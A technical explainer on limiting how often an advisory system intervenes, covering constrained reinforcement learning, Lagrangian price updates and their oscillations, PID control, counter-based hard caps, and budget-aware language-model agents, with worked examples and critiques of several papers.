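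### What the finished policy guarantees

After exploring, RFE-CMDP solves the linear program for a chosen D, using its estimates in place of the true rewards and transition probabilities. Chen and colleagues' Corollary 1 says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting policy satisfies two conditions:

- Its expected reward is at most 2ε below the best achievable within the budget D.
- Its expected number of interventions is at most D + ε.

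Both bounds hold simultaneously for every D between 0 and H. With D = 2 and ε = 0.1, the policy averages at most 2.1 interventions per episode and loses at most 0.2 in expected reward.

The policy's true average number of interventions is at most D + ε. The linear program ensures that the policy averages at most D interventions in the model, and the model predicts the expected number of interventions to within ε, as it does for any reward.

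The proof for the reward is harder because the planner may reject the true best policy. Suppose the budget is two interventions and that policy averages exactly two, but the model predicts 2.05. The planner will reject the policy for exceeding the budget, so comparing its predicted reward with its true reward is not enough.

Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by using strong duality. Both in the model and in reality, the best reward achievable within the budget equals the lowest upper bound from the Lagrangian. Since the model is accurate to within ε at every penalty on advice, its lowest bound is at most ε below the real one. The planned policy's predicted reward is therefore at most ε below the true optimum. Its true reward may be another ε lower, so the policy is at most 2ε below the optimum.

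Corollary 1 allows the same error for every budget, so the guarantee is proportionally weaker when D is small. With an ε of 0.5, the average can exceed a budget of five by 10 percent and a budget of one by 50 percent. Reducing ε from 0.5 to 0.1 to protect the smaller budget would multiply the exploration bound by about 25. A designer could also absorb the error by entering a slightly smaller D in the linear program.

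The guarantee covers only the average amount of advice the finished policy gives. A single episode can still exceed the budget by chance, and the guarantee does not limit advice given during exploration.

### Learning for one budget at a time

UC-CFH, the optimistic method by Kalagarla and colleagues, is given the budget at the start and plans only for that budget. It adapts an algorithm for unconstrained problems from Christoph Dann and Emma Brunskill's *Sample Complexity of Episodic Fixed-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2015).

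UC-CFH first calculates a plausible range around each observed transition frequency. If a particular next state followed a recommendation in 30 percent of n cases, the half-width of the range is:

√(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 × L/n) + 7L/(3(n − 1))

L is a logarithm that depends on the size of the problem and the allowed probability of failure. On a task the size of the main *Flappy Bird* map, L is about 15. After 100 observations, the half-width is about 0.6, so the range excludes almost no values. After 10,000, the half-width is about 0.03.

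Kalagarla and colleagues choose a policy and a set of probabilities from these ranges in a single linear program, which has a separate unknown for every combination of step, state, choice and next state. Dividing each unknown by the total for its step, state and choice gives a transition probability, and two additional inequalities keep that probability within its range.

The system follows the policy for many episodes and counts how often each pair of state and choice comes up. When a pair's count has at least doubled since its last update, and the pair has come up some minimum number of times, the system updates its estimate for that pair and solves the linear program again.

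Kalagarla and colleagues prove that the number of episodes with a policy outside the tolerance ε grows as H²C²SA/ε², where C is the largest number of states that can follow a given state and choice. Dann and Brunskill's algorithm also restricted the variance of the plausible probabilities. Kalagarla and colleagues dropped that restriction to keep the planning problem linear, so their bound grows with C² instead of C.

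### Comparing the two bounds

Chen and colleagues conclude that their rate, H⁵SA/ε², grows more slowly with the number of states than UC-CFH's rate, H²S³A/ε². The comparison is less favourable once the details are included.

The full bound in their Theorem 2 is H⁵SA/ε² multiplied by a logarithmic factor and by (6 log(4HSA/(εδ)) + S). The headline rate leaves out the last S, but the appendix includes it and gives H⁵S²A/ε². The S³ for UC-CFH applies only if every state can follow every other, so that C = S. In *Flappy Bird*, the bird has three moves, each leading to a known cell, so C is only 3.

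The main map has 140 states, 20 steps and three actions. With ε = 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds are:

| Method and version of the bound | Formula | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| RFE-CMDP, headline rate | H⁵SA | 1.3 billion |
| RFE-CMDP, with the extra S | H⁵S²A | 188 billion |
| UC-CFH, if any state can follow any other | H²S³A | 3.3 billion |
| UC-CFH, with C = 3 | H²C²SA | 1.5 million |

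On the headline rates, RFE-CMDP does better than UC-CFH in the worst case for C. With the extra S included, it does worse unless there are more than H³ = 8,000 states. When C is 3, its bound is over 100,000 times as large as UC-CFH's, and covering five budgets instead of one offsets very little of that difference.

The bounds also count different kinds of episodes. The RFE-CMDP bound limits the number of exploration episodes, all of which have advice at every step. The UC-CFH bound limits the number of episodes that use a policy missing the reward or budget target by more than ε, and some of these may stay within budget but earn too little. UC-CFH's analysis also assumes that the transition probabilities are the same at every step, while Chen and colleagues' analysis lets them change. A designer can remove this assumption by making the step part of the state, which adds another factor of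 H to the bound.

Neither bound is a realistic estimate of how much data a designer would need. Chen and colleagues ran their budget experiment for 1,500 episodes. With the printed constants and δ = 0.1, W on the main map would remain at its maximum of 20 until the system had made the same recommendation in the same situation about 770,000 times. Every recommendation would therefore have the same score throughout the 1,500 episodes, and W would give no guidance about what to explore. The stopping rule would require each recommendation to be made more than a trillion times at the starting position. UC-CFH would be no more practical, because its printed rule would allow the first update only after roughly ten million visits to a single state and choice. A usable version of either method needs much smaller constants, which the proofs don't cover.

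This is partly because the bounds allow for the hardest possible task of a given size. They cover 8,400 combinations of step, state and recommendation on this map, but at most 420 of them can occur, because the bird moves forward one column per step and its column therefore determines the step.

### The *Flappy Bird* budget experiment

Chen and colleagues tested both methods on the simpler map in which the player needs at least two pieces of advice to reach the best result. They set D = 1, but because the budget is an average, a policy can still meet it by giving two pieces of advice in half the games and none in the others.

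Both methods updated their policies every 50 episodes, and the researchers repeated the experiment five times. They did not use the stopping rule, so the results show how well the approach works after a fixed amount of data and do not test Corollary 1. The paper's main text identifies the simulated player as the one that avoids walls, but the appendix identifies it as the one that chases stars. The star-chaser fits the description of the map better, since without advice that player takes an early star and hits a wall.

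With a budget of one (D = 1), RFE-CMDP approached the best achievable reward slightly faster than UC-CFH. The methods differed more when the researchers planned for budgets of two, three, four and five using what each method had already learned. RFE-CMDP produced near-optimal policies for all four new budgets, while UC-CFH did so only for its original budget.

That result follows from how the methods collect data. A system that plans for one piece of advice per game gains little by visiting places that a player reaches only with three or four. RFE-CMDP visits them because it explores to reduce uncertainty everywhere. The experiment therefore supports the main practical claim for RFE-CMDP, that one period of exploration can serve several budgets. But it is a harsh test of UC-CFH, whose guarantee covers only the budget it was given. A fairer comparison would let UC-CFH keep its data and continue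 learning under each new budget, then count the total episodes and recommendations.

The learning curves also leave out most of the advice that RFE-CMDP gives. Its explorer never defers, so it can't approach the best policy for D = 1. The curve must show the policy that the system would use if it stopped exploring at that point. UC-CFH plays the policy it plans. Over 1,500 games, a budget of one recommendation per game allows 1,500 on average. RFE-CMDP would give 30,000 if each game lasted 20 steps, although crashes would end some games early.

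The main comparison uses the *value gap*, which is the best reward possible within the budget minus the current policy's reward. The value gap doesn't show whether a policy stays within its budget, and a policy that exceeds it can even have a negative gap, because it earns more reward than any policy within the budget could. Chen and colleagues plot the advice count gap separately in the appendix, and a designer needs both measures to judge a policy.

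### Exploring with real people

Unlike a simulated player, a person may tire of advice, so advising at every step can change the behaviour the system is trying to measure. The driver in the motorway example might follow the first recommendation half the time during exploration, when advice comes at every junction, but 80 percent of the time once advice becomes rare. The assistant would then predict 2.5 recommendations per trip for a policy that would actually average 1.6. With a budget of two, it would reject that policy and withhold useful advice.

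If adherence instead fell after exploration ended, the finished policy could exceed its budget even with a lot of data, because all of it would come from people who were getting advice at every step. To check for this, the designer would have to run the finished policy at its intended frequency and measure adherence again.

The number of states is another obstacle. The main *Flappy Bird* map has 140, and RFE-CMDP needs separate data for each pair of state and recommendation. A navigation assistant that distinguished 1,000 junctions, five levels of traffic and four times of day would have 20,000 states. With three possible recommendations in each state, trying each pair 25 times would take 1.5 million recommendations. Pooling data from many drivers would make that feasible, but the assistant would learn the average driver's adherence, and its advice count could be wrong for any particular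 driver.

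## Putting a price on advice and adjusting it during training

A navigation assistant can learn directly from rewards that include a fixed penalty for each intervention, which avoids collecting separate data on thousands of traffic situations. Standard reinforcement learning can do this without a model of the roads or the driver, and a neural network can apply what it learns at one junction to similar ones. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) applies the same idea to single decisions. Each source of advice has a fixed penalty, giving no advice has none, and the system weighs the expected loss from each option against its penalty.

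The charge has to match the scale of the reward. In the ten-decision problem, a charge of 0.3 limits advice to the hard decisions. If the designer multiplied every reward by ten, the gains from advice would rise from 0.5 and 0.1 to 5 and 1, and the same charge would lead to advice on all ten decisions. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) that multiplying all rewards by a constant leaves the best policy unchanged but multiplies the right charge by that constant. A charge that works when the reward is minutes saved is therefore 60 times too small when the reward is seconds saved.

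Stooke and colleagues reduce this problem by rescaling the cost so that, at a price of 1, reward and cost have equal influence on each policy update. In a simulated robot task, learning was then almost identical whether they divided or multiplied the rewards by ten. Rescaling makes settings easier to transfer between tasks, but the designer still has to find the price that meets a particular budget.

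### A fixed charge in two video games

Tan and colleagues illustrate the effect of the charge in a small grid world, where reaching the goal earns 10 points and entering water loses 10. With a high charge, their assistant overrides the player only to stop them stepping into the water. As the charge falls, it also starts to steer the player towards the goal.

Their main tests used Lunar Lander, in which a pilot has to land a spacecraft gently on a target, and the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* They simulated four imperfect Lunar Lander pilots:

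- One never fires an engine.
- One plays optimally but has an 80 percent chance of repeating its previous action.
- One plays optimally but has a 25 percent chance of acting at random.
- One only fires the side engines to move towards the landing site.

The simulated Mario player also made random mistakes. For each setting, the researchers trained ten assistants with different random seeds, tested each over 100 episodes and averaged the results. They compared their methods with an earlier one by Reddy, Dragan and Levine, which overrides the player only when the player's action looks much worse than the best one.

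In almost every comparison, the fixed charge reached high scores with the fewest interventions. In Mario, it achieved near-optimal scores while overriding 21 percent of the player's actions. An episode can last 1,600 steps, so it could include more than 300 overrides at that rate.

These results show how well an assistant can do with a suitable charge, but finding one took a lot of training. Tan and colleagues tried 13 charges between 0 and 50 in Lunar Lander, with ten seeds each, so they trained 130 assistants per pilot for a million frames each. They say that choosing the charge requires a full understanding of the reward function. A designer who wanted a particular intervention rate would have to run a similar search, and might have to repeat it for a different pilot.

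### Letting the price follow the count

A system can instead adjust the price while it learns. It repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy for one or more episodes and calculate N̂, the average number of interventions per episode.
2. Raise the price if N̂ is above the budget D, and lower it if N̂ is below.
3. Update the policy using rewards that include the new price.

The usual rule for the second step is:

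λ ← max(0, λ + K × (N̂ − D))

Here λ is the price and K sets how quickly it changes. With K = 0.02 and a budget of two, an average of three interventions raises the price by 0.02. Researchers call this a *primal-dual* method because it updates both the policy, which is the unknown in the original (primal) problem, and the price, which is a Lagrange multiplier and the unknown in the dual problem. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the policy exceeds its limit if the price reacts too slowly and becomes too cautious if the price reacts too strongly.

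The max(0, …) stops the price from becoming negative. Without it, the price would fall below zero if the policy stayed under budget for long enough, and subtracting a negative price would reward the assistant for each intervention.

Tan and colleagues' self-adjusting method updates the price at every step of the game. The user sets a target rate c′, such as 0.1 for interventions on 10 percent of steps, and the printed rule is:

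λ ← λ − α × (c′ − I)

I is 1 if the assistant intervened at that step and 0 otherwise, and α sets the speed of adjustment. The method intervened often whatever the target, and it scored well above the unassisted pilots even with targets of 0, 0.1 and 0.2. Tan and colleagues conclude that it is unsuitable for users who want very few interventions. This weakens their suggestion that a target of 0.1 would let a user express "I do not want to lose control more than 10% of the time".

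One possible reason is that the printed rule lets the price λ go negative, although the optimisation problem it comes from requires λ ≥ 0. With a target of 0.2 and α = 0.01, a price that started at zero would fall to −1 after 500 steps without an intervention. The assistant would then earn a bonus of 1 for each override, even a useless one. This is an inference from the printed rule, and Tan and colleagues did not test it, but it fits their remark that the method encourages the assistant to intervene when the rate is below the target. If it is right, the target worked as a quota to fill as well as a limit.

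A negative price would push interventions up towards the target, but it doesn't explain why they stay far above it. With a target of zero, the rule can only raise the price or leave it unchanged, so a price that starts at zero or above never becomes negative. The assistant may have kept intervening in that case because the price rose too slowly. Suppose it intervened on 500,000 of a million training steps with a target of 0.1. The excess would be 400,000 interventions, which would raise the price by only 4 if α were 0.00001. If one override prevented a crash that would lose far more than 4 points, the assistant would still make it. Comparing the price over time with the intervention rate would show which explanation is right.

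### Why the price and the policy oscillate

Adding the floor doesn't make the policy settle at the budget. In the ten-decision problem, the expected number of interventions drops from three to zero when the price passes 0.5. Suppose K is 0.02, the price starts at 0.47 and the system finds the best policy after every update. The price then repeatedly cycles through 0.47, 0.49 and 0.51, and the expected numbers of interventions at those prices are three, three and zero.

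The average over the cycle is exactly two, so the signed violations cancel out. But the policy exceeds the budget by one intervention, in expectation, in two-thirds of episodes, and gives no advice in the rest. A smaller K makes the price change more slowly and stay closer to 0.5, but the policy still switches between three interventions and none.

The jump is this large because advice is worth the same on every hard decision. If the gains from advice on hard decisions were spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, a price of about 0.43 would limit advice to the two-thirds of them where it helps most, and the policy would average two interventions without any randomness. A real task with many different situations may be closer to this case, where the number of interventions falls in smaller steps as the price rises.

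A delay in the policy's response to the price causes a different kind of oscillation. Neural networks change gradually, so the price keeps rising while the policy is still adapting to earlier increases. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues observed this in their robot that has to divide its time between regions. After about 382,000 practice runs, the price passed the point where the robot should change its behaviour, but the robot changed only after about 390,000. The price kept rising in between, which made the temporary violation larger.

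Suppose the assistant in the ten-decision problem can randomise and learns gradually. Whenever the price is 0.1 above 0.5, the next policy update reduces the expected count by 0.5, and a price 0.1 below 0.5 raises it by the same amount. The price itself rises by 0.2 for each intervention over the budget of two. Starting from a count of 2.5 and the correct price of 0.5, the system goes round in circles:

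| Update | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Expected interventions | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

At update 1 the count is exactly on budget, but the price is at its highest, so the count keeps falling. Stooke and colleagues explain this using control theory, the study of how to steer a changing system towards a target. The standard rule is *integral control*, because the price depends on the total of all past overspending and underspending. The overspending has stopped by update 1, but the price still reflects it.

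### Averaging the policies

Although the individual policies miss the budget, their average can meet it. In the cycle of 3, 3 and 0 interventions, the policies advise on a hard decision with probabilities 1, 1 and 0. The best policy for a budget of two uses the average of these probabilities and so advises on two-thirds of hard decisions.

Averaging policies is harder when they are neural networks. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note that averaging the networks' parameters is not the same as averaging the policies. The designer would have to store every network from training, which the researchers consider impractical, or find another way to represent the average policy. When advice affects which situations come up later, the average for each situation must also give more weight to the policies that reach it more often.

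### Controlling the price more carefully

Stooke and colleagues add two terms to the price so that it responds to current overspending as well as the accumulated total. The price becomes the sum of three parts, with a floor of zero:

- The *proportional* part is K_P × (N̂ − D), which depends on how far the latest count is from the budget.
- The *integral* part is K_I times the running total of N̂ − D, as in the standard rule.
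- The *derivative* part is K_D times the latest increase in N̂, and it is zero if the count fell.

Engineers call this PID control, after the initials of the three parts. The derivative part can raise the price while the count is still below the budget if the count is climbing quickly. In the gradual version of the ten-decision problem, a proportional part with K_P = 0.1 is enough to end the cycle. The expected count then goes from 2.5 to 1.75, 1.63, 1.94, 2.16, 2.11 and 1.98, and the swings keep shrinking.

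Stooke and colleagues tested PID control in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move towards goals and incur a cost for touching hazards. In most of these tasks, the standard rule made the cost oscillate or overshoot its limit and settle slowly. In one of the hardest, where a four-legged robot had to press buttons, adding the proportional part removed the oscillations while keeping the reward high. Across four tasks, the proportional part also reduced the total amount by which the cost exceeded its limit during training, for a wide range of K_I.

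Making the standard rule react faster also reduced oscillations, but the price swung between extremes, so the robots earned less reward. However, PID control has more settings to tune, as *CSPO* (2026) points out, and a stable price doesn't guarantee good results. In a small test in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), PID control produced almost no oscillation but earned much less reward than the best policy. The test used the same step size for every method, so different tuning might have helped.

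Newer methods change the controller or the penalty. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates and compensates for disturbances to the cost. It treats PID and the standard rule as special cases. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a penalty that grows with the square of the violation and takes effect before the price adjusts.

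*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem in the standard formula. For a fixed policy, the price that solves the dual problem is the maximum allowed if the policy exceeds its budget by any amount, and zero if it is under budget. The paper modifies the formula to avoid these extreme responses, and its method met the average-cost budget in all six settings tested.

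None of these controllers removes the jump from three interventions to none in the original ten-decision problem. Removing it requires making the policy itself less abrupt.

### Making the final policy settle

Ding and colleagues make the policy change smoothly by adding a small reward for randomness, called *entropy regularisation*. They also add a term that discourages high prices. Their analysis covers tasks with no fixed end, but the ten-decision problem shows the effect. With a regularisation strength of 0.05, the probability of advising on a hard decision falls gradually as the price rises, from 73 percent at a price of 0.45 to 50 percent at 0.5 and 27 percent at 0.55. The policy therefore has an equilibrium near the budget, at a price of about 0.46 and an average of 2.02 interventions.

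The extra 0.02 comes from the term that discourages high prices. The designer can remove the excess by training with a budget slightly below two. Ding and colleagues similarly prove that a slightly stricter limit lets the last policy meet the real limit in expectation.

They prove that the final policy comes within ε of the best reward and of the limit after a number of updates that grows roughly as 1/ε⁶, so halving the error could take about 64 times as many updates. Müller and colleagues prove that the final policy of a regularised method also converges in tasks with several constraints, assuming the method can evaluate each policy exactly.

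Ding and colleagues' other method predicts where the policy and the price are heading, then bases the actual update on conditions at the predicted point. The number of updates grows only with the square of the logarithm of 1/ε, although the proof requires stricter assumptions and the constants depend on the task. In their small test, the final policies from both methods met the constraint, while the one from a standard primal-dual method violated it. The prediction method achieved the highest reward, and regularisation slightly reduced reward.

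### Giving the policy the current price

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues accept that the policy will keep switching, and control when it switches. They train one policy that takes the current price as an input and learns the best behaviour for every price. After training, the system still counts how often it gives advice and updates the price, but the policy does not have to relearn when the price changes.

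In the ten-decision problem, this assistant would repeat the cycle of 3, 3 and 0 expected interventions for as long as people used it. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that such a system meets its limits on average over an unlimited time, and that its average reward is close to the best possible if the price changes in small steps. They also tested a robot that had to spend at least a set share of its time in each of four regions, and it did so in all 100 runs of 200,000 steps.

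The long-run guarantee allows the assistant to go far over budget at the start. The procedure begins with a price of zero, at which the assistant in the ten-decision problem advises on every decision. With K = 0.02, it would give about 25 pieces of advice above the budget before the price reached 0.5, and later trips would not make up for them. Halving K would double that number. The designer can avoid most of this excess by starting from the last price in training.

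Continuing to update the price helps when conditions change. In the earlier winter weather example, a fixed policy's average rose to 2.67 interventions per trip. If the price kept updating, the assistant would switch between four expected interventions per trip and none, and the average would return to two. The driver would still get too much advice on some trips and none on others.

### Learned prices for language-model agents

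The most recent evidence comes from AI agents that have to limit their own use of resources. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, trained language models to complete tasks within budgets for steps, generated tokens (pieces of text) or calls to other software. As with an advice budget, the agent has to decide when to use a limited allowance. One agent also has to work with many different budgets. But these budgets do not cover advice to people, and no person in the experiments could ignore the agent or tire of it.

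Two of the training methods learn a separate price for each of six budgets. If all the budgets shared one constraint, the agent could exceed the tight ones and make up for it on the generous ones. Each price applies when an attempt exceeds its budget, not to every unit spent. The price rises if more than 5 percent of attempts at that budget go over, falls if fewer do, and never drops below zero. It is capped so that solving a task over budget never scores worse than failing it within budget.

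This limits the share of episodes that exceed the budget, which is much stricter than limiting the average number of interventions. In the ten-decision problem, an adviser that spoke with the same probability at every decision could average only about 0.87 interventions per episode if it were to exceed two in no more than 5 percent of episodes. Lamb and colleagues' agents can do better because they see their remaining budget after every turn.

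The researchers compared ten methods in eight experiments. They measured how often each solved a task within budget, and how far it fell short of the best method at each budget:

| Method | Penalty for exceeding the budget | Average shortfall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Dual | A learned price, plus a penalty for the size of the excess | 2.92 |
| Gate | No reward for the attempt | 3.33 |
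| Rate | A learned price only | 7.46 |

A learned price by itself did worse than giving no reward for attempts over budget. Lamb and colleagues suggest this is because their training compares eight attempts at the same task and budget. If all eight go over, the price is the same for each and cancels out of the comparison, so the agent can't learn from it which attempt was closest to the budget. Dual also penalises attempts by how far they go over, which usually differs between them.

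For the larger of the two models, Dual's price rises by 0.057 per update if every attempt exceeds the budget, but falls by only 0.003 if none does. It can therefore reach its maximum of 0.5 in nine updates, but would then need 167 to return to zero, and training lasts only 120. If the agent often exceeds the budget early on, the price could stay high long after it has learned to stay within budget. Lamb and colleagues did not test whether this made the agents too cautious.

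Dual's lead over Gate is small compared with the variation between training runs. Most comparisons used one random seed, and when the researchers retrained a different method with two more seeds, its success rate varied by about ten percentage points at some budgets. The results are stronger evidence for penalising policies that exceed the budget than for choosing Dual over Gate, since the best of the penalty methods clearly outperformed training on task success alone. But no method kept every attempt within budget, and Lamb and colleagues say a strict budget still needs a cutoff.

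## Enforcing a hard cap with a counter

A strict cutoff requires a record of how much advice the current episode has already used. The adviser starts each episode with a counter, b, set to the cap D, and then follows three rules at every step:

1. The policy takes the counter as an input, so its choice depends on both the ordinary state s and the number of interventions left.
2. Each intervention lowers b by one. Deferring leaves it unchanged.
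3. When b reaches zero, the software blocks every option except deferring.

The result is an ordinary MDP whose states are the pairs (s, b). With a cap of two, the counter can be 2, 1 or 0, so a road network model with 1,000 states grows to 3,000. The limit now determines which actions are available in each state, so no separate constraint is needed. Backward planning works again, and the best policy needs neither a penalty on interventions nor randomness.

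### Why the cap holds from the first episode

The counter starts at D, falls by one with each intervention and can't go below zero, so no episode can contain more than D interventions. The cap holds regardless of the roads, the driver's adherence or the quality of the policy. Even an untrained neural network that picks its actions at random stays within the cap in its first training episode. In the winter weather example, the policy for an expected budget of two averaged 2.67 interventions per trip, while a counter starting at two would limit every trip to at most two.

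The block has to sit between the policy and the driver, because a policy that is only penalised for extra advice during training may still give it. The designer also has to define an episode carefully, since an app that resets its counter when the driver stops for petrol could give four pieces of advice on one journey.

*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, by Jeremy McMahan and Xiaojin Zhu, studies limits of this kind in general. Each action can use a random amount of the budget, of any size, and the running total must stay within the budget at every moment. The paper's method removes any action that could break the limit, given how much the system has used so far. In general, this can still leave the system with no allowed action, just as a driver who takes only roads they have enough fuel for may reach a town where every road out requires more fuel than they have left.

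An adviser can't get stuck in this way because deferring never uses any of the budget. McMahan and Zhu list learning without any violations as an open question, but an advice cap avoids the difficulty because the designer knows in advance that each intervention uses exactly one unit of the budget.

### Planning with two interventions

In the ten-decision problem, let V(n, b) be the best expected gain from the last n decisions with b interventions left. It is zero when n or b is zero. For a decision where advice is worth g, the planner compares two options:

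- Advising gives g + V(n − 1, b − 1).
- Deferring gives V(n − 1, b).

V(n, b) is the average of the better option over hard decisions (g = 0.5, probability 0.3) and easy ones (g = 0.1, probability 0.7). Working backwards from the last decision gives these values:

| Decisions remaining | One intervention left | Two interventions left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.220 | 0.220 |
| 2 | 0.304 | 0.440 |
| 3 | 0.363 | 0.549 |
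| 5 | 0.433 | 0.721 |
| 9 | 0.484 | 0.905 |
| 10 | 0.489 | 0.929 |

If the first decision is hard, advising gives 0.5 + 0.484 = 0.984 and deferring gives 0.905, so the adviser should advise. If it is easy, advising gives only 0.584, so the adviser should defer. The average is 0.3 × 0.984 + 0.7 × 0.905 = 0.929.

Under the full policy, the adviser speaks at every hard decision until it runs out of interventions. It speaks at an easy one only when it has at least as many interventions left as there are decisions remaining, because staying silent would then leave an intervention unused. Every episode therefore contains exactly two interventions.

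The best policy under an expected budget of two gains 1.0, so the hard cap lowers the gain by 0.071. Unlike a hard cap, an expected budget lets the adviser save interventions on trips with few hard decisions and use them on trips with many. Under the cap, at least one intervention goes to an easy decision on the 15 percent of trips with fewer than two hard decisions. On the 62 percent of trips with more than two, the driver faces at least one hard decision without help.

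The loss is about 2 percent of the achievable gain for a cap of one, 7 percent for two, 15 percent for three and 5 percent for four. It is largest at three because that is the average number of hard decisions.

With a counter, the penalty for giving advice is no longer fixed but depends on how many interventions and decisions remain. In the table, using one of two interventions at the first decision reduces the value of the remaining nine decisions from 0.905 to 0.484, a penalty of 0.42. If the adviser had only one intervention, the penalty would be 0.48. At the last decision it is zero. The adviser compares acting now with waiting, as in optimal stopping, and the counter tracks how many interventions are left.

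### Why the policy has to change too

A designer might take the best policy for an expected budget and simply cut it off after two interventions. That policy advises on only two-thirds of hard decisions in order to keep its average down. With the cutoff in place, the average no longer needs protecting, yet the policy still skips a third of the hard decisions it could afford. The following table compares this with other ways of using the allowance:

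| Policy | Average interventions | Episodes with more than two | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy for an expected budget of two | 2.00 | 32% | 1.000 |
| Best policy with a cap of two | 2.00 | None | 0.929 |
| Advise on the first two hard decisions only | 1.82 | None | 0.911 |
| Expected-budget policy, cut off after two | 1.52 | None | 0.758 |
| Advise on the first two decisions of any kind | 2.00 | None | 0.440 |
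| Advise on 29% of hard decisions, with no counter | 0.87 | 5% | 0.437 |

In the last row, the adviser has no counter and instead advises less often. It averages 0.87 interventions, gives up more than half the gain, and still exceeds the limit in one episode in twenty. McMahan and Zhu prove that the loss from ignoring how much of the budget has been used can be arbitrarily large in some problems, even with one state, two actions and two steps.

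### Spending too early, hoarding and slow learning

A cap doesn't ensure that the adviser uses its interventions well. An untrained adviser that tossed a coin to choose between speaking and deferring would use both interventions in about four decisions on average and gain 0.44. Hoarding interventions also reduces the gain. An adviser that used one on the first hard decision and always kept the other for the tenth decision would gain about 0.70.

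Using up the budget early also slows learning. The coin-tossing adviser would have an intervention left at the tenth decision in only 2 percent of episodes, so it would collect almost no data on late advice. A designer can fix this during training by choosing two of the ten decisions at random before each episode and giving advice only on those. Each decision then gets advice in 20 percent of episodes, and no episode exceeds the cap.

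The larger number of states matters less when interventions are counted in whole units. The bound on training data in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* grows in proportion to the number of different running totals, and a cap of two allows only three. Costs of many different sizes are much harder to handle, and planning with them is NP-hard in general. In the paper's experiment, each of 15 steps had its own randomly chosen cost, which allowed up to 32,768 totals, and exact planning took about a minute.

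McMahan and Zhu also describe a faster method that rounds costs down. It handled 100 steps in about two seconds, but the total can slightly exceed the budget. Planning for a slightly smaller budget prevents this but may greatly reduce the reward, because a small change in the budget can rule out a whole action. If each piece of advice cost 1.01 units instead of 1, a budget of two would cover only one piece. A designer who wants an override to count for more than a recommendation should therefore use simple weights, such as two and one.

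The same recorded data can be reused for several values of the counter. In *SeqRoute*, Xu, Zheng and Wang (2026) recorded conversations with language models and worked out where the money would have run out in each one under five different budgets. This turned about 477,000 recorded steps into 2.38 million. The method is valid there because the remaining budget affects neither the models' answers nor the user's next question. It would fail for advice to people if they tired of interruptions, since a driver who has just heard two recommendations may respond differently to a third.

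In the paper's own tests, replaying reduced the share of conversations that ran out of budget from 83 to 79 percent at the tightest limit, but increased the share at all three looser limits.

### Hard caps in the video games

Tan and colleagues tested a counter in Lunar Lander and *Super Mario Bros.* alongside their two penalty methods. The assistant receives the game state, the player's intended action and the number of overrides left. Once none are left, the game always carries out the player's action. The assistant also loses points for trying to override then, which is meant to teach it to use its overrides well while it still has them.

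They tried caps from 0 to 1,000 overrides in Lunar Lander, where an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, and from 0 to 400 in *Super Mario Bros.* The method let them control the amount of help more evenly than the other methods did. For three of the four simulated Lunar Lander pilots, the method performed about as well as the earlier one by Reddy, Dragan and Levine, but worse than both penalty methods.

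It did "extremely poorly" with the "laggy" pilot, which tends to repeat its previous action. Tan and colleagues explain that this pilot needs more overrides because it takes many more steps to finish. A cap of 100 overrides covers 40 percent of the steps in a 250-step landing but only 10 percent of those in a 1,000-step one. A fixed cap can therefore give the least help per step to the person who struggles most.

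One remedy is to refill the counter during the episode, for example by adding two interventions after every ten junctions. The theory of anytime constraints already covers this, because it treats a refuelling stop as a negative cost. Refilling would limit the advice a driver gets per stretch of road, so slow or long trips would not use up the whole allowance early.

The printed algorithm also differs from the paper's description. It replaces a blocked override with the player's action before checking whether to apply the penalty, so the penalty falls on the last permitted override, which reduces the counter to zero, and not on blocked attempts. If the experiments used this version, training would have discouraged the assistant from using its final override. That would make little difference with caps of 25 or more, and it would not explain the laggy pilot's results.

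### Penalising an empty counter instead of blocking

Blocking works when the system knows how much of the budget an action will use. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) deals with robots whose budget use depends on how they move, for example on how close a pendulum swings to a forbidden angle. The method adds the remaining budget to the state but doesn't block any actions. Once the budget runs out, a large fixed penalty replaces the normal reward at every step.

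They prove that if the penalty were infinite, any policy with a finite total cost would stay within the budget in every episode with probability 1. Training requires a finite penalty, so the guarantee holds only approximately. In their double-pendulum test, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs with unusually high costs. Raising it to 10,000 or more produced more of these runs, which the researchers attribute to numerical problems. The method also doesn't prevent overspending during training.

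Their results show why the policy needs the counter as an input. When they removed it from the double-pendulum task and kept the penalty, the policy left much of its budget unused and performed much worse. It could not distinguish a run with plenty of budget left from one that was nearly out, so caution was the best response to both. In a simpler pendulum task, removing the counter made little difference. Every run began in almost the same position, so the elapsed time already indicated how much of the budget the policy had used.

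A counter also lets one policy work under many limits. Sootla and colleagues trained a policy with random starting budgets between 5 and 100, then tested it at 40 and 80. It stayed within both budgets more reliably than a policy trained only at 60. An advice system could let each driver choose a cap in the same way, but the designer would have to train it with simulated drivers or volunteers who accepted the higher caps.

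### The same device for calls to a larger model

AI developers face a similar problem when a small language model handles most of a task and can call a large one only a limited number of times. *All Language Models Large and Small* (Chen, Du and Mguni, 2024) presents a system for this called LONDI-B. Its policy receives the number of calls left, and calls beyond the budget incur a penalty. The researchers chose not to block these calls because they wanted the system to learn during training whether to save calls for later.

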